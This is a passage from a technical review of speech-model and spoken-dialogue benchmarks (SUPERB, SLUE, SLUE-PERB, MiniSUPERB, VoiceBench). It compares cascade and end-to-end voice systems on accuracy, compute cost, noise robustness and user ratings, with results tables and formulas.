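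Other results also suggest that names matter a great deal. Sedláček and colleagues' Gemma system scored 42.2 per cent on SpokenWOZ but only 24.8 on MultiWOZ turns that people read aloud, even after extra training on spoken MultiWOZ. *Joint Speech and Text Training* (Vendrame, Yusuf and colleagues, 2025) reports similar scores for a 12-billion-parameter model, 43.0 on SpokenWOZ and 23.5 on spoken MultiWOZ. Both systems did far better on SpokenWOZ, even though spontaneous conversation ought to be harder than reading aloud. A benchmark suite should report the two scores separately, because an average would mix the ability to follow natural speech with the ability to spell new names.

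All these recordings share a limitation with the earlier tracking challenges: a recorded caller cannot react to a new system's mistakes. In a position paper for a young researchers' roundtable, Druart (2023) argued that future datasets should provide several continuations at each turn. If a system mishears a hotel's name, the caller might correct it in one continuation and accept the wrong hotel in another. Researchers could then measure which misunderstandings ruin a conversation and which are harmless.

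Recording every branch would be impossible, because a SpokenWOZ conversation has about 18 user turns, and two continuations at each would produce 2¹⁸, or 262,144, endings. A practical dataset would have to branch only at a few turns where systems often fail, such as those containing names. The alternative is a synthesised caller that can respond to anything, which live tests of voice agents now use.

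## SUPERB and SLUE: suites for speech models and the cost of running them

Druart and colleagues compared a cascade with an end-to-end system using one pair of pretrained parts. Repeating that comparison with other speech models, more tasks and several random seeds multiplies the computation needed. Speech researchers faced this problem when they built their own versions of GLUE, and it shaped what those suites measure.

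### One frozen model and ten small heads

By 2021, several groups had pretrained models on unlabelled speech, for instance by training them to predict hidden stretches of a recording. Each group tested its model on different data and in a different way. *SUPERB* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2021) tested 14 such models on the same ten tasks.

They freeze the pretrained model, which means that its parameters stay fixed. The model turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, 50 or 100 per second, at each of its layers. For each moment *t*, a weighted sum combines the vectors *h* from all *L* layers into one:

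hₜ = α₁hₜ¹ + α₂hₜ² + … + α_L hₜᴸ

The weights α are never negative and add up to 1. A small network called a head takes the combined vectors and produces the answer. Yang and colleagues train the head and the weights together on labelled data, separately for each task. The heads have the same design for every model, and a public leaderboard shows the results.

The table compares HuBERT Large, one of the strongest models in 2021, with a filterbank, which measures the energy in different frequency bands and involves no pretraining.

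| Task | What the head works out | Metric | Filterbank | HuBERT Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phoneme recognition | the individual speech sounds | error rate, % | 82.0 | 3.5 |
| speech recognition | the words | word error rate, % | 23.2 | 3.6 |
| keyword spotting | which of ten commands it hears, if any | accuracy, % | 8.6 | 95.3 |
| spoken term search | whether a recording contains a spoken query | term-weighted value | 0.006 | 0.035 |
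| speaker identification | which known speaker is talking | accuracy, % | 0.0 | 90.3 |
| speaker verification | whether two recordings have the same speaker | equal error rate, % | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| speaker diarisation | who speaks when | error rate, % | 10.1 | 5.8 |
| intent classification | the action, object and place in a command | accuracy, % | 9.1 | 98.8 |
| slot filling | the type of each slot | F1 | 69.6 | 89.8 |
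| emotion recognition | which of four emotions the speaker expresses | accuracy, % | 35.4 | 67.6 |

Freezing saves computation because training normally involves a forward pass, which computes an answer, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MiniSUPERB*, assume that the backward pass costs twice as much as the forward one. Let U be the cost of a forward pass through the pretrained model, D the cost of one through the head, and S the number of training steps. On that assumption:

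frozen model: S × (U + 3D)

full fine-tuning: S × (3U + 3D)

When the head is small, freezing therefore saves almost two thirds of the operations. It also saves memory, since the GPU no longer has to store the data needed to adjust hundreds of millions of parameters. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimate in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* that fine-tuning the speech model wav2vec 2.0 Large takes four to eight GPUs, while their method, which keeps the model frozen, needs one. By then they had extended SUPERB to 15 tasks and 33 models, and other groups had submitted 14 models.

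Details of the procedure still affect the results. Earlier studies often gave the head only the model's last layer. With that method, the smaller "base" version of wav2vec 2.0 has a phoneme error rate of 28.4 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent for HuBERT Base. With the weighted sum, the rates are 5.7 and 5.4 per cent, so the gap came mainly from which layers of wav2vec 2.0 hold the information.

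The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, also affects the scores. At the default rate, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT score almost the same on speaker identification, at 66.7 and 67.4 per cent. At the best rate for each, wav2vec 2.0 reaches 75.2 per cent and HuBERT 81.4. A fair comparison therefore has to include a search for each model's best learning rate, which multiplies the number of training runs.

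Some differences on the leaderboard are also too small to trust. In speaker diarisation, three large models had error rates of 5.53, 5.62 and 5.75 per cent, and Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among them. They warn that the models might rank differently with other heads, but they lacked the computing resources to test several heads for each task.

### SLUE: human speech and free licences

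SUPERB's two language-understanding tasks are of limited use for building dialogue systems. Shon, Arora and colleagues (2022) note in *SLUE Phase-2* that many models score close to 100 per cent on SUPERB's intent task and that its slot-filling data is synthesised speech. The first SLUE suite used recordings of people for two understanding tasks, sentiment and named entities, and *SLUE Phase-2* added four more tasks.

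| Task | Recordings | Labelled training data | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment | conversations from YouTube | 12.8 hours | F1 |
| named entities: find and classify names | European Parliament | 14.5 hours | F1 |
| entity location: find when a name occurs | European Parliament | none | frame F1 |
| dialogue acts | scripted banking calls | 6.8 hours | F1 |
| question answering | questions read aloud, spoken Wikipedia articles | 244 hours | frame F1 |
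| summarisation | TED talks | 664 hours | ROUGE, BERTScore |

Frame F1 measures how well the stretch of audio the system selects overlaps with the correct one. ROUGE compares a summary with a reference by shared words, and BERTScore compares them by similarity of meaning. Most of the training sets are small because labelling speech is expensive and a pretrained model should need few examples.

Licences limited the choice of data in both suites. Researchers usually test phoneme recognition on the TIMIT dataset, but SUPERB left it out because it isn't free, and so had no earlier results to compare with. Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations with dialogue-act labels, also has licence restrictions, so Shon and colleagues hired annotators to relabel a free set of banking calls, using categories based on Switchboard's. The speech in these calls is less natural because 59 speakers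 acted them out from scripts. The licence for the TED talks is free but forbids commercial use and the sharing of altered versions.

The first SLUE suite had a single average score. Shon and colleagues dropped the average because few pretrained models suit such different tasks, and because it might discourage researchers from building a good system for only one task.

They also compared pipelines (cascades without the synthesiser) with end-to-end models. The results for dialogue acts were:

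| System | Word error rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| correct transcript, then the text model DeBERTa | 0% | 72.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 adapted to the calls, then DeBERTa | 2.1% | 70.7 |
| best ready-made NeMo recogniser, then DeBERTa | 4.8% | 69.1 |
| Whisper, then DeBERTa | 8.1% | 65.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0, end-to-end | – | 57.9 |

The end-to-end model trails the best realistic pipeline by 12.8 points, but the architecture may not be the reason. Only the pipeline includes a model pretrained on text, and the speech model was the small version of wav2vec 2.0. Two years later, a team that included seven of the ten SLUE Phase-2 researchers fine-tuned the large version with a somewhat different method and scored 71.3, which closed the gap.

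### SLUE-PERB: three ways to use the same speech model

That later result comes from *On the Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models for Spoken Language Understanding* (Arora, Pasad and colleagues, 2024). Its benchmark, SLUE-PERB, tests whether SUPERB's low-compute method ranks the same models highest as methods that need more compute. It compares six models. HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM were pretrained on unlabelled speech; WavLM resembles HuBERT but was trained on more varied and noisier speech. Whisper and OWSM, an open reproduction of Whisper, were trained on transcribed speech. The sixth is a small model pretrained on another labelled understanding dataset.

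Arora and colleagues used each model in three ways. They froze it and trained a light head, as in SUPERB; froze it and trained a heavy head with 12 encoder layers and 6 decoder layers; and fine-tuned the model along with a light head. The table shows the winner for each task.

| Task | Frozen, light head | Frozen, heavy head | Fine-tuned, light head |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment | Whisper, 49.6 | wav2vec 2.0, 53.3 | Whisper, 51.8 |
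| named entities | WavLM, 64.5 | WavLM, 69.7 | WavLM, 66.3 |
| entity location | WavLM, 72.0 | WavLM, 72.6 | WavLM, 71.7 |
| question answering | WavLM, 17.4 | WavLM, 22.5 | too expensive |
| summarisation (BERTScore) | needs a decoder | Whisper, 83.8 | too expensive |
| dialogue acts | OWSM, 66.3 | OWSM, 69.4 | HuBERT, 72.7 |
| parameters to train, millions | 0.3–12 | 32–125 | 84–570 |

WavLM is the best choice for named entities whichever method a developer uses. For dialogue acts, HuBERT ranks last with a light head and first after fine-tuning. For sentiment, wav2vec 2.0 ranks fifth with a light head, first with a heavy one, and last after fine-tuning.

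Spearman's rank correlation shows how much two rankings agree. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation ρ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Between the light-head and fine-tuned rankings, ρ is 0.43 for named entities and −0.14 for dialogue acts. These figures are rough because there are only six models, and the scores have no estimates of random variation. Some rank changes also involve very small gaps. For example, the six heavy-head sentiment scores are all within 3.6 points of each other. HuBERT's rise on dialogue acts is harder to dismiss as random variation, because HuBERT started 18 points behind OWSM.

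A light head mainly measures how easily a small network can extract information that the speech model already provides. The ranking of frozen models is therefore a poor guide for a developer who plans to fine-tune one.

The heavy head gave the best scores on most tasks and requires training far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. But it makes the finished system more than 2.5 times slower, which would be a serious drawback in a voice assistant. Arora and colleagues recommend fine-tuning with a light head where speed matters.

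Their best end-to-end systems still trailed published pipelines on sentiment (53.3 against 65.5) and question answering (22.5 against 43.3). Both pipelines contained a large pretrained text model, so these gaps have the same two possible explanations as the earlier one. However, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (Pasad, 2025) reports that end-to-end models can beat pipelines at recognising and locating named entities.

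### How many training runs a comparison takes

SLUE-PERB involved at least 72 trained systems, not counting the speech-recognition tests. Each of the six models required four systems with the light head, five with the heavy head and three for fine-tuning, with one system serving both named-entity tasks. Arora and colleagues list eight learning rates and three warm-up lengths (the period over which the learning rate rises) among the settings they searched. Trying all 24 combinations for every system would take 1,728 training runs. Repeating only the final 72 with five random seeds, as Mehri and colleagues did for their small-data results on DialoGLUE, would add 288 runs.

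Even SUPERB, which keeps the models frozen, takes several days to evaluate each one, according to Wang and colleagues. They designed MiniSUPERB as a quick substitute during development. It keeps four tasks (speech recognition, speaker identification, noise removal and separating two voices) and a tenth of the training data. It runs each recording through the frozen model only once and stores the vectors on disk, so training the head no longer involves the large model.

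For WavLM Large, this cuts the work by 97.5 per cent, from 3.3 × 10¹⁸ multiply-and-add operations to 8.2 × 10¹⁶. On a GPU that sustained 10 trillion of these operations per second, the time would fall from about 92 hours to a little over two. The stored vectors take up about 570 gigabytes for a large model, but storage is much cheaper than GPU time.

MiniSUPERB combines the four tasks in one score:

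score = (1000 / 4) × Σ (model − baseline) / (best − baseline)

Each term measures how far a model has moved from the filterbank baseline towards the best result on that task. This avoids RADDLE's problem of averaging scores with different maximums. But a new record on one task reduces that task's weight and can change the order of models already on the list.

MiniSUPERB's ranking of 11 entries matches that of a ten-task version of SUPERB with a ρ of 0.982. The two rankings differ only by two swaps between neighbours. One swap is between HuBERT Large and wav2vec 2.0 Large, in fourth and fifth place, and a developer might have to choose between these models. Much of the high correlation comes from easier distinctions, such as that between WavLM Large and a plain filterbank. MiniSUPERB is good enough for discarding weak designs, but Wang and colleagues recommend the full suite for the final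 ranking.

### Audio language models and the cost of testing

Newer suites test audio language models, which take in sound and follow an instruction such as "name the speaker's emotion". These models need no separate head for each task, so organisers can add tasks without training anything. Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2, a 2024 benchmark that many research groups contribute to, has 180 tasks. It covers music and environmental sounds as well as speech, according to *AU-Harness* (Nguyen, Surapaneni and colleagues, 2025).

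The main expense is now running the models. Gan, Held and Yang (2026) tested 18 models on 40 tasks with about 16,000 items in *Putting HUMANS first*. The open models took about 1,520 hours on NVIDIA A6000 GPUs, and access to the proprietary ones cost $2,400. The GPU time averages 2.1 hours across all 720 combinations of model and task, but the average for the open models is higher because the proprietary ones used none of that time.

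Suppose a laboratory wants to compare six open systems on these tasks in quiet, in noise and over a poor telephone line, with five random seeds:

6 systems × 40 tasks × 3 settings × 5 seeds × 2.1 GPU-hours = 7,560 GPU-hours

That is 315 days on one GPU, or about 39 days on eight, before the laboratory has trained anything.

Most of the items may be unnecessary for ranking models. Gan and colleagues chose subsets by grouping items with similar sound, wording and results, then taking one from each group. On models they had not used for the selection, scores on 50 chosen items correlated at 0.93 with scores on the full benchmark, compared with 0.86 for 50 random items. With 200 items, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.96, so choosing at random loses little at that size. Gan and colleagues also warn that a published set of 50 items would be easy to train on.

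Better software speeds up evaluation without dropping any items. Nguyen and colleagues timed six evaluation toolkits on 500 clips and found speeds from 0.29 clips per second for VoiceBench to 3.32 for their own AU-Harness. AU-Harness divides the data among several copies of a model and sends new requests as soon as there is capacity, so the GPUs spend less time idle. It also specifies the prompts and scoring in a shared configuration file. *UltraEval-Audio* (2026) presents another common framework, with public leaderboards and several Chinese-language tests.

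Standard prompts make results reproducible, but they may not suit every model. In AU-Harness's test of state tracking on SpokenWOZ, Gemini 2.5 Flash led with a joint goal accuracy of 52.1 per cent. Qwen3-Omni scored 11.2 per cent and the older, smaller Qwen2.5-Omni scored 37.3, although Qwen3-Omni was ahead of Qwen2.5-Omni on most other tasks.

Reducing the compute an evaluation needs is of little use if the items don't test hearing. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, gave eight models the questions from three audio benchmarks without the recordings. The models kept 60 to 72 per cent of their scores, though some of this may be guessing. Of the items that did require sound, only 3 to 4 per cent needed the whole clip. Any suite for speech should include a test without the recordings, which takes little compute because there is no audio to process.

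### Fixed recordings and live conversation

None of these suites tests a model in a live conversation. AU-Harness comes closest, since it can carry a model's own answers forward through a SpokenWOZ dialogue, but the caller's turns are still recorded. Its results nevertheless help explain why trackers fail on long calls. Qwen3-Omni's joint goal accuracy approached zero by the fourteenth turn, but accuracy stayed much steadier when Nguyen and colleagues supplied the correct earlier state and scored only the new details. The model therefore struggled mainly with the growing list of details, and less with understanding each new turn.

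Gan and colleagues checked whether scores on fixed recordings predict how people rate a live assistant. They had 776 Americans each talk to one of seven systems for ten minutes and then rate it.

| System | Benchmark score, 0–1 | Overall satisfaction, 1–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.589 | 4.66 |
| GPT-4o audio | 0.575 | 4.98 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.575 | 4.21 |
| Voxtral Small | 0.507 | 3.98 |
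| GPT-4o-mini in a cascade | 0.498 | 4.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini audio | 0.466 | 3.69 |
| Ultravox | 0.384 | 3.34 |

The correlation is 0.85, but the benchmark misses some large differences in user ratings. GPT-4o audio and Qwen3-Omni have the same score, yet users rated them 0.77 points apart, more than four times the standard error. Users also rated the cascade clearly above Voxtral, although it scored slightly lower on the benchmark. Dissatisfied users complained most often about robotic speech (43 per cent), while only 9 per cent mentioned poor speech recognition.

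Gan and colleagues then reweighted 100 benchmark items to predict the ratings, which raised the correlation to 0.98. They acknowledge that this figure is inflated, because they had also used six of the seven systems in each calculation to set the weights. Fitting the weights properly would require ratings of many more systems, and rating these seven had already taken about 129 hours of conversation. Even with simulated callers, every repetition requires a complete conversation.

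## Matched cascades: comparing architectures built on the same language model

In the SLUE results, the architecture of the pipelines was confounded with the text model inside them, so either could explain why the pipelines won.

*From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of the problem by testing each model on audio alone and on transcripts from a separate speech recogniser. The audio came from speech synthesisers reading out 313 requests that call for a tool, such as a booking function. Models scored points for choosing the right tool and filling in the right details.

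| Input | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live |
|---|---|---|
| audio, end-to-end | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| transcript, as in a cascade | 58.9 | 71.3 |

Suppose one laboratory compares Gemini working end-to-end with Qwen in a cascade. The end-to-end system wins by 11.5 points. Another laboratory compares Qwen end-to-end with Gemini in a cascade, and the cascade wins by 10.9. Both would be wrong to credit the architecture. The first gap breaks down as follows:

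70.4 − 58.9 = (70.4 − 60.4) + (60.4 − 58.9) = 10.0 + 1.5

Changing the model accounts for ten points and changing the architecture for 1.5. For Gemini, changing the architecture has the opposite effect. With 313 requests, differences between architectures this small could easily be due to chance.

The choice of language model matters far more. When Laskar and colleagues supplied the correct text, scores rose from 26.6 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 70.7 for one with 32 billion parameters. In the live tests of *EVA-Bench* (2026), a cascade using GPT-5.4 scored 0.628 and one using GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.216. Both used the same speech recogniser, but their synthesisers differed.

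### Does a speech model answer like its own cascade?

Two systems can have the same score and still get different items right. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) therefore compares speech models with matched cascades item by item.

Let A be the audio, T a recogniser's transcript of it and Y the right answer. The mutual information I(A; Y) measures how much the audio reveals about the answer. The amount that the transcript misses is

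ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

ΔI should be close to zero for the topic of a news story but may be large for sarcasm. Billa hypothesizes that where ΔI is about zero, a speech model and a cascade with the same backbone will give the same answer to each item, including the same wrong answers. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this, because two systems can use the same information differently.

Billa tested four speech models and five cascades. Three of the cascades pair the recogniser Whisper with the language model that Billa took to be a speech model's backbone: Llama 3.1 8B for Ultravox, Phi-4-mini for Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2-7B for Qwen2-Audio. The other two pair Qwen2.5-7B with a large Whisper (the "strong" cascade) or a small one (the "weak" cascade). Gemini 2.0 Flash has no matched cascade because Google keeps its weights private.

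The first four tasks below use written datasets read aloud by a speech synthesiser, and the last two use clips from television series. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Strong cascade | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trivia questions | 38.8 | 37.5 | 8.2 | 14.9 | 48.4 |
| topic of a news story, out of 4 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 83.6 |
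| sentiment of a film review (SST-2, from GLUE) | 88.5 | 85.3 | 82.2 | 82.0 | 89.7 |
| commonsense questions, 5 choices | 79.3 | 70.5 | 62.8 | 61.1 | 80.2 |
| emotion, out of 7 | 51.8 | 39.8 | 43.6 | 30.2 | 51.9 |
| sarcasm, yes or no | 60.0 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 68.1 |

These scores are weak evidence about architecture, because the strong cascade is built on a different language model from every speech model in the table. Billa's evidence comes from the matched pairs.

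The main measure is Cohen's κ, the chance-corrected agreement that PARADISE uses for task success. Ultravox and its matched cascade had a κ of 0.93 on news topics, which means they gave the same answer about 95 per cent of the time if the four topics are equally common. κ was 0.78 on commonsense questions and 0.75 on film reviews.

On commonsense questions, Ultravox trails the strong cascade by 8.8 points, and the κ between them is 0.65. Between Ultravox and its own matched cascade, κ is 0.78, and accuracy does not differ significantly under McNemar's test, which compares how many items each system alone gets right. Most of the 8.8-point gap therefore probably comes from the difference in language models. The match is still not perfect, since the κ between the strong and weak cascades is higher, at 0.96.

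Ultravox and its matched cascade also make the same mistakes. When both were wrong about a news topic, they chose the same wrong topic 96 per cent of the time, and in 81 per cent of these shared errors the transcript was correct. For example, both classified a story about a partnership between Cisco and Microsoft as business instead of technology. Billa compares the 96 per cent with a chance rate of 33 per cent, which assumes that all wrong topics are equally likely. But business and technology are easy to confuse, so two unrelated models would probably also share many errors. Stronger evidence of a common cause is that matched pairs shared more errors than mismatched ones.

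Qwen2-Audio behaved differently. Its κ with its supposed match was 0.85 on news topics, 0.54 on film reviews and only 0.05 on sarcasm, where its accuracy was barely above chance. Billa concludes that it processes speech differently from a cascade. But the two systems may not share a language model. According to the *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (2024), Qwen2-Audio is built on Qwen-7B, which is older than the cascade's Qwen2-7B. Billa examined Qwen2-Audio up to layer 31, which is consistent with the 32 layers that *Qwen-Audio* (2023) gives for Qwen-7B. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from a difference in language models, the confound the study set out to remove.

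Phi-4-Multimodal resembled its cascade on news topics (κ of 0.85) but not on emotion (0.23). Gemini fell between the extremes, although Billa could compare it only with the strong cascade. Only Ultravox clearly behaves like a recogniser followed by a language model, so Billa's general conclusion that current speech models are effectively cascades rests heavily on it. Ultravox's behaviour is unsurprising because its developers designed it to imitate a cascade. According to Fixie AI's *Model Card for Ultravox*, they took the encoder from Whisper, kept the language model frozen and trained the system to reproduce the text backbone's output.

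### Looking for a transcript inside the model

Billa also looked for text inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. One method, the logit lens, uses the model's own output layer to convert the numbers at an intermediate layer into words. In Ultravox, almost no recognisable text appeared before layer 16, but by the last layer 34 per cent of the decoded tokens occurred in the true transcript. One recording mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", and the lens produced "the House of Commons in July". In Qwen2-Audio, the share of decoded tokens found in the transcript peaked at 23 per cent.

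Billa then gave this decoded text to a separate copy of Llama. On news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly (κ of 0.94), since a word such as "football" is enough to identify the topic. On film reviews, the copy was 51 per cent accurate, about the same as guessing, while Ultravox scored 84 per cent on the same items. Ultravox must therefore use information that the lens does not show.

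What appears to be the strongest evidence comes from erasure with LEACE, a method that finds and removes the directions in a model's internal activity that predict some property. After Billa removed 159 directions that predict the first word of an utterance, both models scored close to zero on every task. Removing 159 random directions lowered Ultravox's scores by only 4 points on news topics and 1.5 points on film reviews.

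The collapse may not be due only to a loss of understanding. A system that could no longer understand the audio but still answered would get about half of the film reviews right by guessing, so a score of zero suggests that the models had stopped producing usable answers. Billa applied the erasure at nine layers and kept it on while the models generated their answers, which may have damaged their ability to produce words as well as to understand them.

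Billa also found that pitch and loudness can still be read from the last layer of both models. Erasing them lowered Ultravox's accuracy on emotion by only 3.1 points, so the model seems to carry this information without using it much. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy fell by 18 points, but random erasure lowered it even more, so that result is hard to interpret.

### Two opposite results on noise

Billa mixed the synthesised speech with a babble of other voices. With babble as loud as the speaker, the strong cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points, while the speech models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on film reviews and commonsense questions. On film reviews, Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead of the strong cascade to 5.6 behind. The systems have different backbones, but comparing each system with its own score in quiet removes much of the effect of that difference.

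Four months later, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni with a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5 at two sizes, and fine-tuned both systems on the same written examples. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter versions.

| Test | Speech model, quiet | Cascade, quiet | Speech model, loud babble | Cascade, loud babble |
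|---|---|---|---|---|
| smart-home commands, everything right | 99.3 | 98.3 | 65.8 | 60.2 |
| home-assistant requests, intent | 86.0 | 82.0 | 33.3 | 26.1 |
| home-assistant requests, names and values | 65.1 | 59.8 | 22.4 | 20.7 |
| function calls from a company's own product | 90.2 | 89.7 | 55.3 | 44.8 |

Choi and colleagues also gave both systems the correct transcripts, a check that other studies should copy. The scores then differed by less than a point on all four measures. The two language models were therefore about equally good at the tasks, so the gaps in the table come from how the systems handled the audio.

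The difference in material probably explains part of the conflict. Several wrong words can leave a news story understandable but make a short command useless. Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade responded with a command to deactivate the feet. This difference would explain why Choi's cascade lost 38 points on smart-home commands when Billa's lost fewer than five on any task. It doesn't explain why the speech models did better than the cascades. That could be because Choi and colleagues used a different speech model or because they fine-tuned it for each task. They trained each system only once, and the smaller speech model had no consistent advantage on names and values. Speech models also make errors, such as turning an audible request for "rap" into one for "rock".

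### ESPnet-SDS: forty cascades and one end-to-end system

Such comparisons take a lot of work to set up when every system has its own interface and code. Arora, Peng and colleagues (2025) released *ESPnet-SDS*, an open toolkit that makes different systems available through one web page. Its demonstration offers five recognisers, two language models and four synthesisers, which users can combine into 40 cascades, as well as Mini-Omni, an end-to-end model. The toolkit partly provides the common experimental system that Inoue asked for in 2023.

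The toolkit measures the delay of each component and scores the output automatically. When there is no reference transcript, it can compare the speech recogniser's transcript with those of three other recognisers. For replies, it calculates how predictable the text is to another language model and how similar the replies are to one another. For audio, it estimates how listeners would rate the sound. Users can also rate how natural and relevant the replies are.

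Arora and colleagues tried these metrics on 11 hours of telephone conversations from Switchboard. Mini-Omni's predicted naturalness was 2.88 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.05 to 4.07 for the four synthesisers. Its replies were also much more alike, with a self-BLEU (a measure of the overlap between a system's replies) of 93, against 76 and 77 for the two language models. They conclude that current end-to-end systems have poorer audio quality and less varied replies.

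That is a broad conclusion to draw from one model. The comparison was also unequal, because the language models received the whole conversation so far and Mini-Omni received only the latest utterance. In one example, a speaker suggests that students should do public service, and Mini-Omni replies that the topic needs "sensitivity and respect", a stock answer that more context might have prevented. The audio test was unequal too, because the synthesisers read transcripts of real speech, such as "part of i- part of it though", while Mini-Omni spoke its own fluent replies. When two of the synthesisers read fluent replies from a language model, their lead in naturalness grew. The finding about audio quality is therefore fairly secure for Mini-Omni, but the finding about variety is much less secure.

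Later end-to-end models may do better. Users in Gan and colleagues' study preferred GPT-4o audio to a cascade built on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but they preferred that cascade to GPT-4o-mini audio, which has roughly the same backbone as the cascade. Their ratings cover the whole experience and don't isolate sound quality or variety.

*Conversation Coach* (2026), which describes a system for practising difficult conversations at work, provides a more recent comparison. It tested Amazon's Nova Sonic 2, an end-to-end model, against a cascade containing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four LLM judges all found the cascade better at staying in its role and sounding authentic. To separate the effect of the language model from that of the architecture, the paper repeated the test with Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model than Sonnet, in the cascade. This is a sensible check when a company keeps its language model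 secret, but it isn't conclusive, because outsiders don't know whether Haiku is weaker than the language model inside Nova Sonic 2.

### What a matched backbone leaves unmatched

Laskar and colleagues' method partly addresses the problem that companies keep the language models underlying their speech systems secret. Anyone can send a commercial model both audio and its transcript, as Laskar and colleagues did with Gemini and GPT-Realtime. But the transcript goes to a language model already trained on speech, and this training may have made it worse at text than the original model.

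Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, measured two ways in which speech training can cause harm. Let Q be the original text model's predictions for the next word and P those of the model after speech training:

forgetting = Σ D(Q given text ‖ P given text)

misalignment = Σ D(P given text ‖ P given the same content as speech)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. Forgetting is the loss of text ability, and misalignment is how differently the trained model handles text and speech. The table shows the effect on average accuracy across six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

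| Speech model | Original text model, text | After speech training, text | After speech training, speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 71.4 | 69.2 | 53.7 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 83.5 | 69.9 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 81.6 | 78.4 | 76.7 |

GLM-4-Voice lost about 20 points in all, and two thirds of that loss was already present with text input. Qwen2-Audio did almost as well as before on text but much worse on speech. A plain comparison with a cascade would not distinguish these two failures. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the matched cascade scored 79.4, 2.7 points above the speech model. Choi and colleagues may have reversed this order by fine-tuning both systems on the task, which left them equally good with text.

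Training can also preserve the backbone's text ability. Cuervo and colleagues trained their model, SALAD, to take speech as input and reproduce the original text model's predictions. The version with 7 billion parameters lost no text ability, but its score of 75.4 was still 4 points below the cascade's.

The amount of speech data is even harder to match. SALAD was trained on about 142,000 hours of recordings, and Cuervo and colleagues say some recent rivals used millions. The cascade's builder can download Whisper instead of collecting speech data, but OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours. Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio start from Whisper's encoder, so they inherit much of the same training. A comparison should count this data if it is meant to show which architecture learns more from the same data, but a developer who can download Whisper can ignore it.

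Parameter counts are a poor guide to delay. Choi and colleagues measured the time to process a request on one GPU:

| Size of language model | Speech model | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 1.07 s | 1.30 s |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.88 s | 1.11 s |

The speech model was about a fifth faster at both sizes. But the larger models were faster than the smaller ones, perhaps because they have 28 layers instead of 36, and layers run one after another. These figures measure the time to a complete written answer, whereas a caller notices the wait before the first sound. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026), a survey of 136 works, cites a business tutorial in which a cascade began speaking after 755 milliseconds, while self-hosted end-to-end models were too slow for live use. Billa also says cascades have lower delay. Which architecture is faster seems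 to depend mostly on the software and hardware that run it.

### The best system or the best-controlled comparison

A company choosing a voice assistant may not need a matched comparison, because one of a cascade's main advantages is that it can use a better language model than its rival. On Laskar and colleagues' requests, Qwen3-32B scored 70.7 when given correct text, while Qwen3-Omni scored 60.4 on audio. A cascade built on Qwen3-32B could therefore lose several points to recognition errors and still score higher. Matching the language models would hide this advantage. In speech translation, *Hearing to Translate* (2025) notes that cascades have again outperformed other systems in recent evaluation campaigns, especially cascades that combine strong speech models with strong language models.

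Negi and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare systems under the conditions in which people will run them. They also note that the two categories increasingly overlap, because some systems use a speech model to hold the conversation and a separate text model to reason and call tools. Laskar and colleagues advise companies to choose an end-to-end model only if it improves accuracy, delay and cost in their own setting, and otherwise to stay with a cascade.

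This advice is good for buyers but less useful for deciding what to build. A comparison of the best available systems may be out of date as soon as either side adopts a new language model. A laboratory that saw only that Ultravox scored 8.8 points lower on commonsense questions might have abandoned the architecture, even though a stronger language model would probably have made up most of the difference.

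Locating a fault also takes a controlled test, even for a buyer. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests only the language model, but under the conditions of a real call, with imperfect transcripts and sentences split across several messages. A developer who knows the language model is at fault can replace it and keep the recogniser. With an end-to-end model, the closest equivalent is to run the same items three times, once each with correct text, a recogniser's transcript and the original audio. The two text runs cost much less than the audio run. The three scores show whether the model fails at the task or at listening.

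## VoiceBench and URO-Bench: scoring answers given in speech

Running the same items as text and as audio requires spoken questions with known answers and a way to grade the replies. Several suites now provide both, mostly for single-turn conversations.

### Written questions read aloud

Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) assembled 5,783 spoken requests for *VoiceBench*. Most come from tests written for text models.

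| Set | Requests | What the model has to do | How it is graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 636 | answer open-ended questions | GPT-4o mini, 1 to 5 |
| CommonEval | 200 | answer open-ended questions | GPT-4o mini, 1 to 5 |
| SD-QA | 553 | answer factual questions | two automatic graders |
| OpenBookQA | 455 | choose one of four answers on science | accuracy |
| MMSU | 3,074 | choose one of four answers on academic subjects | accuracy |
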